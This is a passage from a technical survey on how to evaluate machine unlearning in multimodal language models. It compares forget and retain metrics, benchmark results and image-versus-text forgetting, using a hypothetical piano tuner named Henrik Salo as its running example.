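$$D_{\text{JS}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)},$$

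where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, both distances run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

In an example with ten questions about Salo, a raw ratio below 0.5 counts as a sign of knowledge. The original model shows this sign on 8 questions, the retain-only reference on 2 and the unlearned model on 4. If each model's cumulative distribution of ratios differs most from the reference's at 0.5, the KS statistic is 0.6 for the original model and 0.2 for the unlearned one. With the ratios sorted into only these two groups, the JS distances are 0.53 and 0.19. Unlearning has moved the model most of the way to the reference. If it had reduced the count to 0, the KS statistic would also be 0.2, so unlike accuracy, these distances penalise a model for going past the reference.

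Some papers report the KS test's p-value instead of the statistic, but the p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. A gap of 0.15 gives a p-value of about 0.2 with 100 questions per model and far below 0.001 with 1,000. Dontsov and colleagues tested the p-value by training ten models on growing portions of their data, from 10% to 100%, and comparing each with the model trained on all of it. A good measure should improve steadily as the portion grows. The JS distance did, but the p-value was the same at 10% and 20% and moved in the wrong direction at larger portions. They therefore define forget quality as one minus the JS distance.

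Both distances compare distributions of ratios without matching them question by question. A model that can still give Salo's address but not his job could have the same distribution as one that can give his job but not his address. Interpreting the distances also requires an estimate of how much two retrained models differ by chance. Chen and colleagues list the retain-only model at a KS statistic of 0.150 and a JS distance of 0.337 from the retain-only reference, although a model compared with itself should score 0. The fine-tuned model is closer to the reference, at 0.140 and 0.281. If the reference came from a separate training run, 0.150 would be the ordinary difference between two such runs, and nine of the ten unlearned models would be within it. Chen and colleagues don't explain the figures, so their KS and JS results can't show which method came closest to retraining.

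### Why zero is the wrong target

Sarwar and colleagues formally require an unlearned model to be close to a retrained one. A retrained model doesn't score zero, because it still guesses, infers a plausible job from a portrait, and reproduces the usual phrasing of an answer. In CLEAR, the model trained only on the retained data scored 0.19 on a combined forget metric, against 0.35 for the model before unlearning. Gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimization and RMU all scored 0.00. Dontsov and colleagues describe these zero scores as perfect unlearning, but add that the methods also destroyed the retained knowledge.

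Selected forget-set results from Chen and colleagues show the same problem across several metrics.

| Model | Multiple choice | Fill-in | ROUGE-L | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, before unlearning | 38.78% | 13.54% | 0.242 | 0.499 |
| Retain-only reference | 36.73% | 12.50% | 0.207 | 0.254 |
| NPO | 30.61% | 12.50% | 0.209 | 0.345 |
| Gradient difference | 4.08% | 8.33% | 0.155 | 0.168 |
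| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | 0.003 | 0.000 |

On multiple choice questions, a model unlearned with gradient difference scores almost 33 percentage points below a reference model that never saw the forget set. The published percentages all fit a test of 245 questions, with 10 correct answers for the unlearned model and 90 for the reference model. If each question has four options, random guessing would get about 61 right. Not knowing the answers can't explain a score of 10, so the unlearned model must either avoid the right option or fail to choose any option.

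Gradient difference scored 0.85% on multiple-choice questions about the retained people, compared with 36.74% for the fine-tuned model. Most of its apparent forgetting on this test therefore looks like a lost ability to answer such questions about anyone in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues print four example conversations that test forgetting, and the gradient difference model still stated the target fact in two of them. Gradient ascent stated none of the four target facts, but it also failed to give the right answer in all four retain examples and often produced repetitive text.

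Over-forgetting can leak the secret when a model selectively avoids the right option. Suppose someone asks a model 20 times where Salo lives, each time offering Tampere and three different towns as options. A model that chose at random would have only a 0.3% chance of never picking Tampere, so someone who saw 20 misses in a row could reasonably conclude that Tampere was the answer.

### When the two reference models score alike

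The retain-only reference is a useful target only if the original model's scores differ enough from it. On multiple choice the two differ by 2.05 points, or 5 questions out of 245. If the questions behaved like independent draws, chance alone would commonly shift the difference between two such scores by about 4 points. On fill-in questions the gap is about one point, consistent with a single blank out of 96. Scoring models by their closeness to the reference would therefore give the untouched model a nearly perfect mark. KL minimization would also do well on multiple choice, where its score of 37.14% is within half a point of the reference, even though its answer probability has barely moved, from 0.499 in the original model to 0.489.

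On held-out questions about the same people, the retain-only reference even outscored the fine-tuned model, 40.41% to 27.35%. This gap of 32 questions is too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen. The retain-only model can't know more about people it never saw, so it must be better at answering multiple-choice questions in general. It also scored much higher on questions about real celebrities, 50.91% to 29.90%, although neither model's fine-tuning was meant to change what it knew about them.

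The narrow gap agrees with the earlier finding by Kwon and colleagues that fine-tuning on MLLMU-Bench teaches models few of the facts. Fine-tuning still had some effect, since the answer probability is nearly twice as high in the fine-tuned model as in the reference. Both models learned from answers in the same style, so style alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though some of it may come from memorised wording.

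A simple calculation makes the width of the gap visible. Let $s_o$, $s_u$ and $s_r$ be the scores of the original model, the unlearned model and the retain-only reference. The share of the gap that unlearning closed is

$$g = \frac{s_o - s_u}{s_o - s_r}.$$

A value of 0 means no change, 1 means the model has reached the reference, and anything above 1 is over-forgetting. Measured by answer probability, NPO closed $(0.499 - 0.345)/(0.499 - 0.254) = 63\%$ of the gap, gradient difference 135% and gradient ascent 204%. Measured by multiple-choice accuracy, the change was four times the gap for NPO and about 17 times for gradient difference. The accuracy gap is only 5 questions, while gradient difference changed the score by 85, so the gap is too small to use as a scale. The evaluator should drop the metric or find facts that the original model knows better.

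### How combined scores hide the problem

A composite score can carry the zero target into a ranking without the reader noticing. Chen and colleagues define forget quality as

$$\text{FQ} = \frac{1}{5}\left[ F + T + (1 - p) + (1 - D_{\text{KS}}) + (1 - D_{\text{JS}}) \right].$$

Here $T$ is the normalised truth ratio and $p$ is the answer probability. $F$ averages one minus each of the multiple-choice, fill-in and ROUGE-L scores over the forget and held-out questions. The five-term mean is $(0.999 + 0.393 + 1.000 + 0.670 + 0.810)/5 = 0.774$ for gradient ascent and $(0.769 + 0.452 + 0.746 + 0.850 + 0.663)/5 = 0.696$ for the retain-only reference.

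The model that unlearning is supposed to imitate thus scores lower than a model that can no longer answer. Eight of the ten methods score higher than it does. The fine-tuned model, which has forgotten nothing, scores 0.687, only 0.009 below the model to be imitated. The direction of the truth ratio explains part of this. Replacing $T$ with $1 - T$ would widen the gap between these two reference models to about 0.057, but gradient ascent would still score higher than both.

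Dontsov and colleagues combine ROUGE, a probability score and the truth ratio through a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest of the three. That makes sense for retained knowledge, where one failure should count heavily. On the forget set, where low scores indicate forgetting, one low score can make a model appear to have forgotten more than it has. A model that refuses to answer might score 0.01 on ROUGE and 0.5 on each of the other two, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.03 even though the model retains some support for the right answer.

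Even matching the reference on a combined score proves little. When Dontsov and colleagues repeated their experiment on the QwenVL2 model, gradient difference reached a forget metric of 0.05, the same as the retain-only model. Its forget quality, which uses the JS distance, was 0.36, while the untouched model had 0.97. The distance showed that gradient difference had badly damaged the model, but it barely distinguished the untouched model from the retain-only model, which scores 1.00 by definition.

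### A test of 13 metrics

Chen and colleagues tested the reliability of 13 metrics by applying them to models whose exposure to the target facts they had controlled. They adapted the design from Dorna and colleagues, who had tested 12 metrics on a one-billion-parameter text-only model. The multimodal version uses LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 10% forget set from MLLMU-Bench.

Chen and colleagues first built two pools of models, one with the knowledge and one without it. They fine-tuned each model in the first pool on one of three datasets that contain the correct facts: the full dataset, a version with paraphrases or a version with biographical text. They fine-tuned each model in the second pool on the retain set alone, the retain set plus wrong answers to the forget questions, or the retain set plus biographies of unrelated celebrities. The wrong answers test whether a metric responds to the facts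 or only to familiar questions, and the celebrity biographies test for the effect of the format. Chen and colleagues trained models on each of the six datasets at five learning rates.

A faithful metric gives higher knowledge scores to the pool of models with the knowledge than to the pool without it. Chen and colleagues measure this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores above a randomly chosen model without it. If three models with the knowledge score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and three without it score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the model with the knowledge scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.89. An uninformative metric gets 0.5.

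They then tested whether a metric's verdict holds up when somebody alters the model, a quality they call robustness and this table lists as stability. For this they used unlearned models that the metric in question judged successful, leaving out any that had lost more than 20% of their utility. Let $m(M)$ be the metric's forgetting score for a model $M$, with higher values for more apparent forgetting. Stability under quantization is the score after quantization divided by the score before, capped at 1. If the score drops from 0.80 to 0.72, the result is 0.90. For relearning, they briefly trained the unlearned model $M_u$ and a retain-only reference $M_r$ on the same forget examples and compared how far the forgetting score dropped in each:

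$$\min\left( \frac{\text{drop in } m(M_r)}{\text{drop in } m(M_u)},\; 1 \right).$$

If the reference drops by 0.2 and the unlearned model by 0.4, the result is 0.5. The unlearned model relearned the facts twice as fast, which suggests that they were never fully removed and that the metric registered forgetting before it was complete. The harmonic mean of the two results is the stability score, and the harmonic mean of stability and faithfulness is the overall score.

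| Metric | Faithfulness | Stability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.950 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.870 | 0.978 | 0.921 |
| Truth ratio | 0.814 | 0.996 | 0.896 |
| KS test | 0.991 | 0.804 | 0.888 |
| Answer probability | 0.924 | 0.853 | 0.887 |
| GradNorm | 0.813 | 0.943 | 0.873 |
| LOSS | 0.813 | 0.821 | 0.817 |
| JS distance | 0.934 | 0.689 | 0.793 |
| ZLIB | 0.826 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
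| Fill-in accuracy | 0.626 | 0.986 | 0.766 |
| Min-K% | 0.816 | 0.703 | 0.755 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.604 | 0.954 | 0.740 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.586 | 0.426 | 0.493 |

GradNorm, LOSS, ZLIB, Min-K% and Min-K%++ are membership-inference scores.

In the faithfulness column, multiple-choice accuracy scored the model with the knowledge higher in only about 60 of 100 pairs, little better than chance, and fill-in accuracy did almost as badly. This agrees with the narrow gap between the two reference models on the same benchmark. Both metrics are highly stable, but this doesn't make up for their low faithfulness, because a metric that barely detects the knowledge will also barely detect its return.

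The KS test separated models with the knowledge from models without it almost perfectly, but it had an advantage because it measures distance from a retain-only reference, and some of the models without the knowledge were trained on that same retain set. The result is also hard to reconcile with the method comparison, where the fine-tuned model was slightly closer to the reference than the retain-only model was.

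BLEU ranked first with a score of 0.950, but that score may overstate its reliability. Chen and colleagues warn that overlap metrics may depend on shared wording between the model's answers and the reference answers. Their paraphrasing instructions reworded the questions but kept the answers unchanged, and the expanded answers could use only facts from the originals. The models with the knowledge therefore learned from text close to the reference answers used to compute BLEU. A model that had learned the same facts from a newspaper might express them differently and score much lower. It is somewhat reassuring that BLEU still separated the pools well even though the wrong-answer models had practised the same questions.

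The stability formula may also overstate BLEU's stability. If the forgetting score is one minus BLEU, a rise in BLEU from 0.05 to 0.10 under quantization lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.90, which gives a stability of 0.95 even though the overlap has doubled. The formula tends to make any metric whose forgetting scores start near 1 look stable.

It is doubtful that the ranking would hold elsewhere, because the test covers only one benchmark, one forget-set size and one base model. Dorna and colleagues got a very different result for ROUGE on text-only data. It scored 0.79 for faithfulness and 0.93 for stability under quantization, but only 0.48 for stability under relearning, compared with 0.964 for ROUGE-L in the multimodal test. Many of the text-only models classified as unlearned based on ROUGE recovered the facts faster than the reference model learned them.

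### Which metrics to combine

For invented people, answer probability is a good first metric. It separated the two pools well, left a usable gap between the reference models, and doesn't depend on which words the model generates. Scoring the fact-bearing tokens separately makes it more precise, and ReMem's exposure score can also show where the true answer ranks among the candidates.

The evaluator also needs the model's written answers, because those are what a user sees. BLEU or ROUGE-L can summarise them, alongside a direct check for the key fact, which would mark "Tampere" as correct and "Henrik Salo lives in Turku" as wrong. The reworded held-out questions also matter. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which rewording the input could raise the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

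The truth-ratio distance to the retain-only reference helps detect over-forgetting and collapse. The KS statistic is preferable to its p-value for measuring this distance. The distance between the reference and a second retain-only model, trained with a different random seed, shows how much variation is normal. Multiple-choice accuracy is worth adding only where the original model clearly outscores the reference.

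These measures are more informative side by side than as an average, since the pattern of agreement points to what happened.

| Pattern on the forget questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Overlap falls, answer probability stays near the original | Refusal or suppression |
| Both reach the reference's level, and the distance is no larger than between two retrained models | Consistent with forgetting |
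| Both fall well below the reference | Over-forgetting, or collapse if retained people suffer too |
| Neither moves | Little or no forgetting |

For real people and concepts there is usually no retain-only reference, so evaluators can't compute the distances and don't know what values to aim for on the other metrics. Dontsov and colleagues describe a partial substitute, which is to test the model on examples it never saw in training and see how it behaves without the relevant knowledge. For a real piano tuner, the evaluator could ask the same questions about comparable tuners the model has never encountered. If the model assigns their home towns an average probability of 0.2, then 0.2 is a more sensible target than zero for the tuner it is meant to forget.

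## Testing forgetting with images and with text

A model that scores low on questions showing Henrik Salo's portrait may still correctly answer questions that name him, so an evaluator has to test each fact both ways and consider the two results together.

### Asking for the same fact twice

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, build such pairs of questions for a benchmark called UNLINK-VL. They write each fact as a triple $(E, r, o)$ of an entity, a relation and the correct answer. For Salo, one triple would be (Henrik Salo, home town, Tampere). Each triple gives two questions:

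$$Q_T = G_T(E, r), \qquad Q_M = (I_E,\; G_M(E, r)).$$

$G_T$ produces a question that contains the name, such as "Where does Henrik Salo live?" $G_M$ produces one that refers to a picture $I_E$ instead of the name, such as "Where does the person in the image live?" The relation and the answer stay the same, so any difference between the two scores should come from how the question identifies Salo.

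Comparing forgetting with images and with text works only if the model could answer both versions of a question before unlearning. Liu, Chen and colleagues kept only entities that two families of models recognised by name and from each of two pictures. They used one picture for unlearning and the other for testing. The picture question must also leave out the name. In MLLMU-Bench, the fill-in sentences include the person's name, so even when a portrait is included, a model can complete them without recognising the face.

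Each pair has four possible outcomes:

- The model answers both questions. It has not forgotten the fact.
- It fails with the portrait and answers by name. It still knows the fact but no longer gets to it from the face.
- It answers with the portrait and fails by name. The fact leaks through the picture.
- It fails both. The fact may be gone, or the model may be refusing or unable to answer questions in general.

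The evaluator should count these outcomes fact by fact, because two averages may not show how much a user could still recover. Suppose the model answers 50 of 100 questions about Salo when given the portrait and 50 of the same 100 when given the name. A user who tries both can recover only 50 facts if the model answers the same questions each time, but all 100 if the two sets don't overlap.

### Removing a face or removing a person

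Researchers disagree about which outcome counts as success. *MMUnlearner* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2025) defines multimodal unlearning as removing the link between a concept and its visual appearance. The model should fail to recognise the target in pictures, but still answer unrelated questions about what it sees and keep its text knowledge about the target. *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same goal and calls unlearning successful if the model fails the image question and still answers the text one. Liu, Chen and colleagues instead argue that a fact should become unavailable through both images and text, however the developer removed it, because a deletion request may identify the knowledge in one form and later users may ask for it in another.

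Chew and colleagues, following Huo and colleagues' distinction, call the narrower result association removal and the broader one concept removal. The request determines which one a developer needs. Salo might advertise his piano tuning under his own name and object only to strangers identifying him from a photograph. Association removal would meet that request, and deleting his trade from the model would go further than he asked. If he wants the model to stop revealing where he lives, association removal fails, because anyone who knows his name can still ask the model for his address. Under Wang, Niu and colleagues' definition, the model should keep textual knowledge, and their example of such knowledge is a home address.

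The two goals also need different baselines. For concept removal, the evaluator can use the retain-only reference. Huo and colleagues want the model to behave as if it had never encountered the target's images, so their baseline would be a model trained on Salo's written profile but not on his portrait. Such a model would score near chance on questions that show the portrait and as well as the original model on questions that give his name.

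Papers with opposite goals can report scores from the same benchmark. On MLLMU-Bench, Liu, Dou and colleagues want accuracy on text questions about the forget set to fall, while Huo and colleagues want it to stay high. When Huo and colleagues applied gradient ascent to LLaVA-1.5-7B, using only image questions, this accuracy fell from 38.4% to 32.5%, which counts as forgetting under the first goal and damage under the second. It looks more like damage, because text accuracy for retained people fell almost as much, from 37.5% to 32.2%. Accuracy on image questions about the forget set fell only from 45.8% to 43.2%, even though the method trained on those questions.

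Huo and colleagues propose a method that compares how strongly each weight affects image questions about the target with how strongly it affects everything the model should keep, including text questions about the target. It then changes only the weights that affect the image questions more. On Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy on image questions about the forget set fell from 55.2% to 44.0%, while text accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 54.4%. This pattern is consistent with association removal, but the model still answers many of the image questions correctly. Huo and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, which makes their comparison with gradient ascent less reliable than these before-and-after scores.

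Wang, Niu and colleagues protect text knowledge by leaving the language model unchanged and training only the image encoder and the connector. They reason that recognition happens mainly in the encoder and connector, and recall in the language model. A text-only question never passes through the parts they train, so its answer can't change, and the text score gives no evidence of how precisely the method works. More informative tests are image questions about other people and questions about Salo's portrait that don't depend on who he is, such as what colour his coat is.

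### Association and concept removal on real knowledge

Chew and colleagues' benchmark, GEMMU, includes both picture and text questions about its real concepts. On Qwen3-VL-8B, RMU lowered accuracy on multiple-choice image questions about the forget concepts from 88.82% to 2.48%, but accuracy on the text version fell only from 86.32% to 83.91%. After RMU, the model correctly answered 1.66% of fill-in questions that used pictures and 76.88% of those that used names. Gradient difference lowered accuracy on both kinds of question. Multiple-choice accuracy was 13.91% with pictures and 31.10% with names, and the model got almost no fill-in questions right with either.

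Chew and colleagues summarise each method by its relative drop. They average the multiple-choice, fill-in and free-answer scores and calculate how much of the original average has gone. For RMU with pictures, the average fell from 71.18 to 2.72, so the drop is

$$1 - \frac{2.72}{71.18} = 96.2\%.$$

The table gives this drop for five methods on Qwen3-VL-8B. One is SCRUB, which trains a model to move away from a frozen copy's predictions on forget examples and stay close to them on retain examples. The retained-concept columns apply the same calculation to Chew and colleagues' scores on those concepts, so a negative number there is a gain.

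| Method | Forget, image | Forget, text | Retain, image | Retain, text | Chew and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 96.2% | 1.9% | 4.6% | 1.5% | Association |
| SCRUB | 97.5% | 58.5% | 0.7% | −11.0% | Association |
| Gradient difference | 93.3% | 86.1% | 18.4% | 10.7% | Whole concept |
| Gradient ascent | 50.3% | 49.6% | 52.5% | 47.1% | Whole concept |
| KL minimization | 2.4% | 3.1% | −0.1% | −0.1% | Inconsistent |

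The labels cover both models that Chew and colleagues tested. KL minimization is labeled inconsistent because it did almost nothing on Qwen but lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores by 45.0% with images and 71.3% with text. RMU showed the same pattern on LLaVA as on Qwen, lowering scores by 95.3% with images and 12.8% with text. Most of the text drop was not specific to the target, because text scores on retained concepts also fell, by 12.0%.

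Gradient ascent counts as a whole-concept remover because both of its forget scores fell by half, but its scores on the concepts it should have kept also fell by half. It damaged the model's answers in general without removing any particular concept. Gradient difference fits the label much better, since its scores fell several times as much on the target concept as on the others.

SCRUB falls between the two categories. It cut text performance on the forget concepts by more than half while text scores on retained concepts rose, so the text loss was specific to the target. That is too much deletion for a developer who wants to remove only the visual link, and too little for one who wants to remove the whole concept. On LLaVA, SCRUB was closer to pure association removal, with a text drop of 15.2%.

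RMU is the clearest case of association removal, and Chew and colleagues conclude that the unlearned model can no longer identify what is pictured but retains the facts about it. A model that only failed to recognise a landmark would still guess some multiple-choice answers correctly, so the score of 2.48% suggests that something else happened too. Because RMU disrupts the model's internal states, it may have left the model unable to give a usable answer about those pictures. Asking about the weather in the photograph would help to separate the two explanations, because a model that had lost only the landmark's identity could still answer.

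Chew and colleagues rank methods by retain score minus forget score, counting image and text questions together. RMU therefore loses points for every text question in the forget set that the model still answers correctly, and it came fourth of nine on Qwen, behind SCRUB, gradient difference and refusal training. A developer who wants association removal would count those answers as successes and would have a strong case for ranking RMU first.

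### Unlearning with text or with pictures

The kind of input a developer uses for unlearning also affects whether the model forgets more on questions with images or on text questions. In 2024, Liu, Dou and colleagues ran gradient ascent on LLaVA-1.5-7B twice, once on images with text and once on text alone, to make it forget 5% of the invented people. On multiple-choice questions, each version forgot more when the test used the same kind of input as its unlearning data. Unlearning on images with text also lowered accuracy on text questions, but by less than unlearning on text alone.

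On free-answer and fill-in questions, however, text-only unlearning lowered scores more than image-with-text unlearning did, whether or not the question included a picture. It also did more harm to free answers about retained people and celebrities, so general damage to the model may explain part of its advantage. Liu, Dou and colleagues suspect that it disrupted the model's ability to follow instructions and use context, but acknowledge that they had not found the cause. The names in the fill-in sentences may have contributed, because they let the model recall facts through the text even when a picture was present. The researchers conclude that switching the input type of a method designed for text isn't enough to remove knowledge that the model can reach through both images and text.

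In *UMU-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) address uneven forgetting, which they call modality misalignment. Their benchmark has the same numbers of invented and real people as MLLMU-Bench. They link each piece of knowledge to a text question and an image question, and ask both in multiple-choice, fill-in and free-answer forms. Their alignment metrics measure how consistently a model forgets or retains the same knowledge across the two inputs.

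A simple measure of that kind is the share of facts on which the two answers agree. Suppose the evaluator asks about 20 facts from Salo's profile. The model answers 2 correctly with either the portrait or the name, 3 only with the portrait, 9 only with the name, and 6 with neither. The answers agree on 8 of the 20 facts, or 40%. A model that has forgotten nothing and one that can't answer any question would both score 100%, so an alignment score has to appear next to the forgetting scores and the scores on retained people.

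Wang, Li and colleagues compared text-only, image-with-text and mixed unlearning. Text-only unlearning worked best for text questions and image-with-text unlearning for image questions, while the mixed version improved both. They also varied the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that balance the text loss against the image loss in mixed unlearning. Similar weights gave better alignment and more stable training, while extreme ratios made training unstable and weakened forgetting. Mixing the inputs is therefore a sensible default for removing a whole concept. *UMU-Bench* reports its main comparison of methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and newer models may behave differently.

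### How forgetting transfers in UNLINK-VL

UNLINK-VL tests newer models on knowledge they already had. It has 250 target entities, including people, landmarks, organisations, films and games. It also has 500 related entities that the model should still know. Liu, Chen and colleagues took the facts from Wikidata, a public database, and divided the questions into four subsets, each with text and image versions.

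| Subset | Questions | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | 11,906 | Direct facts about the targets |
| Multi-Hop | 3,398 | Facts that lie one step beyond a direct fact |
| Rewrite | 11,906 | The Forget questions in other words |
| Retain | 20,351 | Direct facts about the related entities |

If Salo were a target, a Multi-Hop question might ask which country his home town is in. To answer, the model would have to identify the town, Tampere, and then the country, Finland.

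Liu, Chen and colleagues wrote two versions of short passages about each target for unlearning. The text-only version names the entity, while the multimodal version shows a picture and replaces the name with a phrase such as "the person in the picture". They trained separate models on each version and tested every model on both kinds of question. They used four methods: GA, NPO, refusal training and direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains a model to prefer a false version of a fact over the true one. They ran each method both by changing all the weights and by using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

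The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-VL-8B before and after NPO unlearning with all the weights trained. The relative drops come from these scores.

| Unlearned with | Tested with | Forget | Relative drop | Retain | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 85.1 → 49.8 | 41.5% | 82.3 → 67.4 | 18.1% |
| Text | Images | 82.6 → 71.0 | 14.0% | 80.8 → 68.9 | 14.7% |
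| Images | Images | 82.6 → 45.2 | 45.3% | 80.8 → 66.1 | 18.2% |
| Images | Text | 85.1 → 62.9 | 26.1% | 82.3 → 69.8 | 15.2% |

Forgetting transferred better from images to text than from text to images. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured the loss in transfer as the relative drop on the kind of input used for unlearning minus the relative drop on the other kind. For NPO, the loss was about 27 points from text to images and 19 from images to text. Across the four methods and both ways of training, the losses averaged 21.2 and 12.2 points, and the loss from text to images was larger in all eight comparisons. The same asymmetry appeared in Qwen3-VL-32B, which they trained only with LoRA, with losses of 14.0 to 16.2 points from text to images and 6.3 to 10.3 points from images to text.

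The Retain scores suggest that forgetting transfers from text to images even more weakly than it first appears. After text-only NPO, accuracy on image questions fell by 14.0% for the targets and 14.7% for the related entities. In the other seven combinations of method and training, the targets never lost more than about 3 points beyond what the related entities lost, and in three they lost less. Text-only unlearning therefore did little to image questions about the targets beyond the general damage it caused. When unlearning used images and the questions used text, the targets lost more than the related entities in all eight combinations, although the difference was only about half a point for GA with all the weights trained.

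In one of Liu, Chen and colleagues' examples, a model that had undergone text-only NPO with all weights trained was asked where Taylor Swift was born. When the question named her, the model replied that it didn't know exactly. When shown her picture instead, it correctly answered "West Reading". An evaluator who used only text questions would find that the model still answered 49.8% of the Forget questions correctly, but a user with pictures would get correct answers to 71.0%. A user who tried both would get at least that many, because the text and picture questions ask for the same facts.

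Part of the explanation may be that text-only training sends no pictures through the image encoder or the connector and so doesn't train them, whereas training with pictures can change both of those parts and the language model. This can't be the full explanation, because answering a question about a picture also relies on facts from the language model, which both kinds of training change.

NPO gave the best result on direct questions when the developer used pictures for both unlearning and testing, but the model still answered 45.2% of them correctly. Multi-Hop accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 50.7%, so in some cases the model may still have used the fact as an intermediate step without stating it.

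### Interpreting Salo's scores

Suppose an evaluator has 100 facts about Salo and 100 about retained people, and tests each fact with two four-option questions, one showing the person's portrait and one giving their name. The original model, the retain-only reference and five unlearned models answer these percentages of the questions correctly.

| Model | Salo, portrait | Salo, name | Others, portrait | Others, name | Verdict |
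|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84 | 86 | 82 | 84 | Knows Salo by both routes |
| Retain-only reference | 26 | 27 | 83 | 84 | Never learned about him |
| A | 27 | 85 | 81 | 84 | Association removal |
| B | 28 | 27 | 80 | 82 | Consistent with concept removal |
| C | 79 | 29 | 81 | 81 | Leakage through the portrait |
| D | 27 | 26 | 29 | 30 | Collapse |
| E | 3 | 2 | 80 | 81 | Over-forgetting by both routes |

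Model A is enough if Salo only wants to stop strangers from identifying him by his photograph. It does not meet a request to delete his address, which it still gives to anyone who types his name. Model B meets the deletion request but removes more than the narrower request requires. Model C meets neither request, yet it would pass a test that used only text questions.

Model D matches the reference almost exactly on questions about Salo, and only the questions about other people show that it can no longer answer. Model E still answers questions about other people, but it scores far below chance on questions about Salo. Reading its replies would show whether it is refusing to answer or avoiding the correct options.

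## Measuring what the model keeps

Suppose Henrik Salo asks a developer to remove only his address from a model. Afterwards the model should still describe his coat, say that he keeps bees, answer questions about other piano tuners, read a street sign and explain an answer step by step. These abilities vary in how closely they relate to the address. Unlearning can damage abilities at one level of closeness and leave those at the next intact, so an evaluator has to test each level and compare the scores with the original model's.

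| Ring | What to ask | Metric | Damage that other rings can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target person | What is this man wearing? Does he keep bees? | Accuracy on the facts and visible details that should stay | Deletion of one fact spreads to the whole person |
| Similar people and tasks | Where does another Tampere piano tuner work? How do I replace a piano string? | Accuracy, refusal rate, graded answer quality | Harmless answers suffer because they resemble the target |
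| Rest of the retain set | What are the other people's jobs? | Held-out accuracy, separately for each question format | The model loses the same kind of knowledge about everyone |
| General benchmarks | What is happening in this street scene? | Accuracy on each benchmark and category | Broad skills such as reading or counting decline |
| Fluency and reasoning | Explain how you reached the answer. | Share of usable replies, share of valid explanations | The model picks right answers but can't write or justify them |

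### Other facts about the same person

Even a model that must forget Salo entirely should be able to describe his portrait. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUSE*, argue that it should withhold his identity but still report his clothing, actions and surroundings. In their preliminary analysis, only about 20% of the tokens in a response depended strongly on evidence about the target. To find those tokens, they replace the face and the name, keep the rest of the input as it was, and measure how the original model's prediction changes:

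$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, Y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x^{\text{cf}}, Y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the token, $Y_{<t}$ the answer before it, $x$ the original image and question, and $x^{\text{cf}}$ the altered version. If "Tampere" has a probability of 0.60 with Salo's face and 0.03 with a stranger's, $\Delta_t$ is about 3.0. If "coat" has probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48, $\Delta_t$ is about 0.04. Ding and colleagues use these values in training, but an evaluator could also use them to decide which words of an answer the model should keep. They also measure visual concept accuracy, which is how well the unlearned model still recognises what is visible. Their method scored highest on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 64.9%.

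Partial deletion requests are harder to satisfy. Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *PPU-Bench*, test them on 500 public figures whom the models already knew. GPT-5.4-mini sorted facts from Wikipedia into basic, normal and sensitive ones, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They then dropped questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered poorly, which left 12,167 image questions and the same number of text questions. The benchmark has three tasks:

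- Complete deletion removes all the facts about 5%, 15% or 30% of the people.
- Selective deletion removes each person's sensitive facts and keeps the basic and normal ones.
- Personalized deletion removes the facts that a particular person might want gone. Three language models answered from that person's point of view, the majority decided, and the researchers reviewed the reasons.

The table shows how the model performed on multiple-choice questions before and after unlearning with gradient difference. Complete deletion here covers 30% of the people. MMBench is a general benchmark for image understanding.

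| Task and model | Forget, image | Forget, text | Retain, image | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.44 → 13.98 | 59.97 → 62.28 | 62.11 → 62.68 | 90.07 → 86.20 |
| Complete, Gemma3-12B | 62.67 → 10.65 | 62.48 → 62.94 | 63.94 → 62.46 | 82.54 → 82.55 |
| Selective, Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.31 → 34.80 | 60.20 → 31.20 | 59.85 → 64.39 | 90.07 → 84.19 |
| Selective, Gemma3-12B | 69.99 → 37.34 | 63.48 → 37.34 | 60.71 → 61.67 | 82.54 → 62.39 |
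| Personalized, Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.48 → 58.86 | 57.45 → 52.72 | 61.19 → 64.79 | 90.07 → 89.65 |
| Personalized, Gemma3-12B | 66.25 → 66.19 | 59.25 → 61.10 | 62.63 → 64.00 | 82.54 → 82.62 |

In complete deletion, the method made the models fail on the pictures, but they could still give the facts when prompted with the person's name. In partial deletion, the forget and retain questions share a portrait and a name and differ only in what they ask about the person. Making the model fail to recognise the face doesn't work here, because the model also loses the facts it should keep.

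Selective deletion removes the same category of facts for everyone, but personalized deletion follows no such rule. One politician may want a divorce removed while another doesn't mind, so the method has to learn what to forget and what to keep for each person. This probably explains why gradient difference removed so little in the personalized task, although the three tasks also use different forget and retain questions.

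The other methods fared no better overall. For personalized deletion, Guang and colleagues report these ROUGE-L scores for written answers to image questions:

| Method | Qwen, forget | Qwen, retain | Gemma, forget | Gemma, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.625 | 0.742 | 0.574 | 0.675 |
| Gradient ascent | Garbled | 0.031 | 0.420 | 0.509 |
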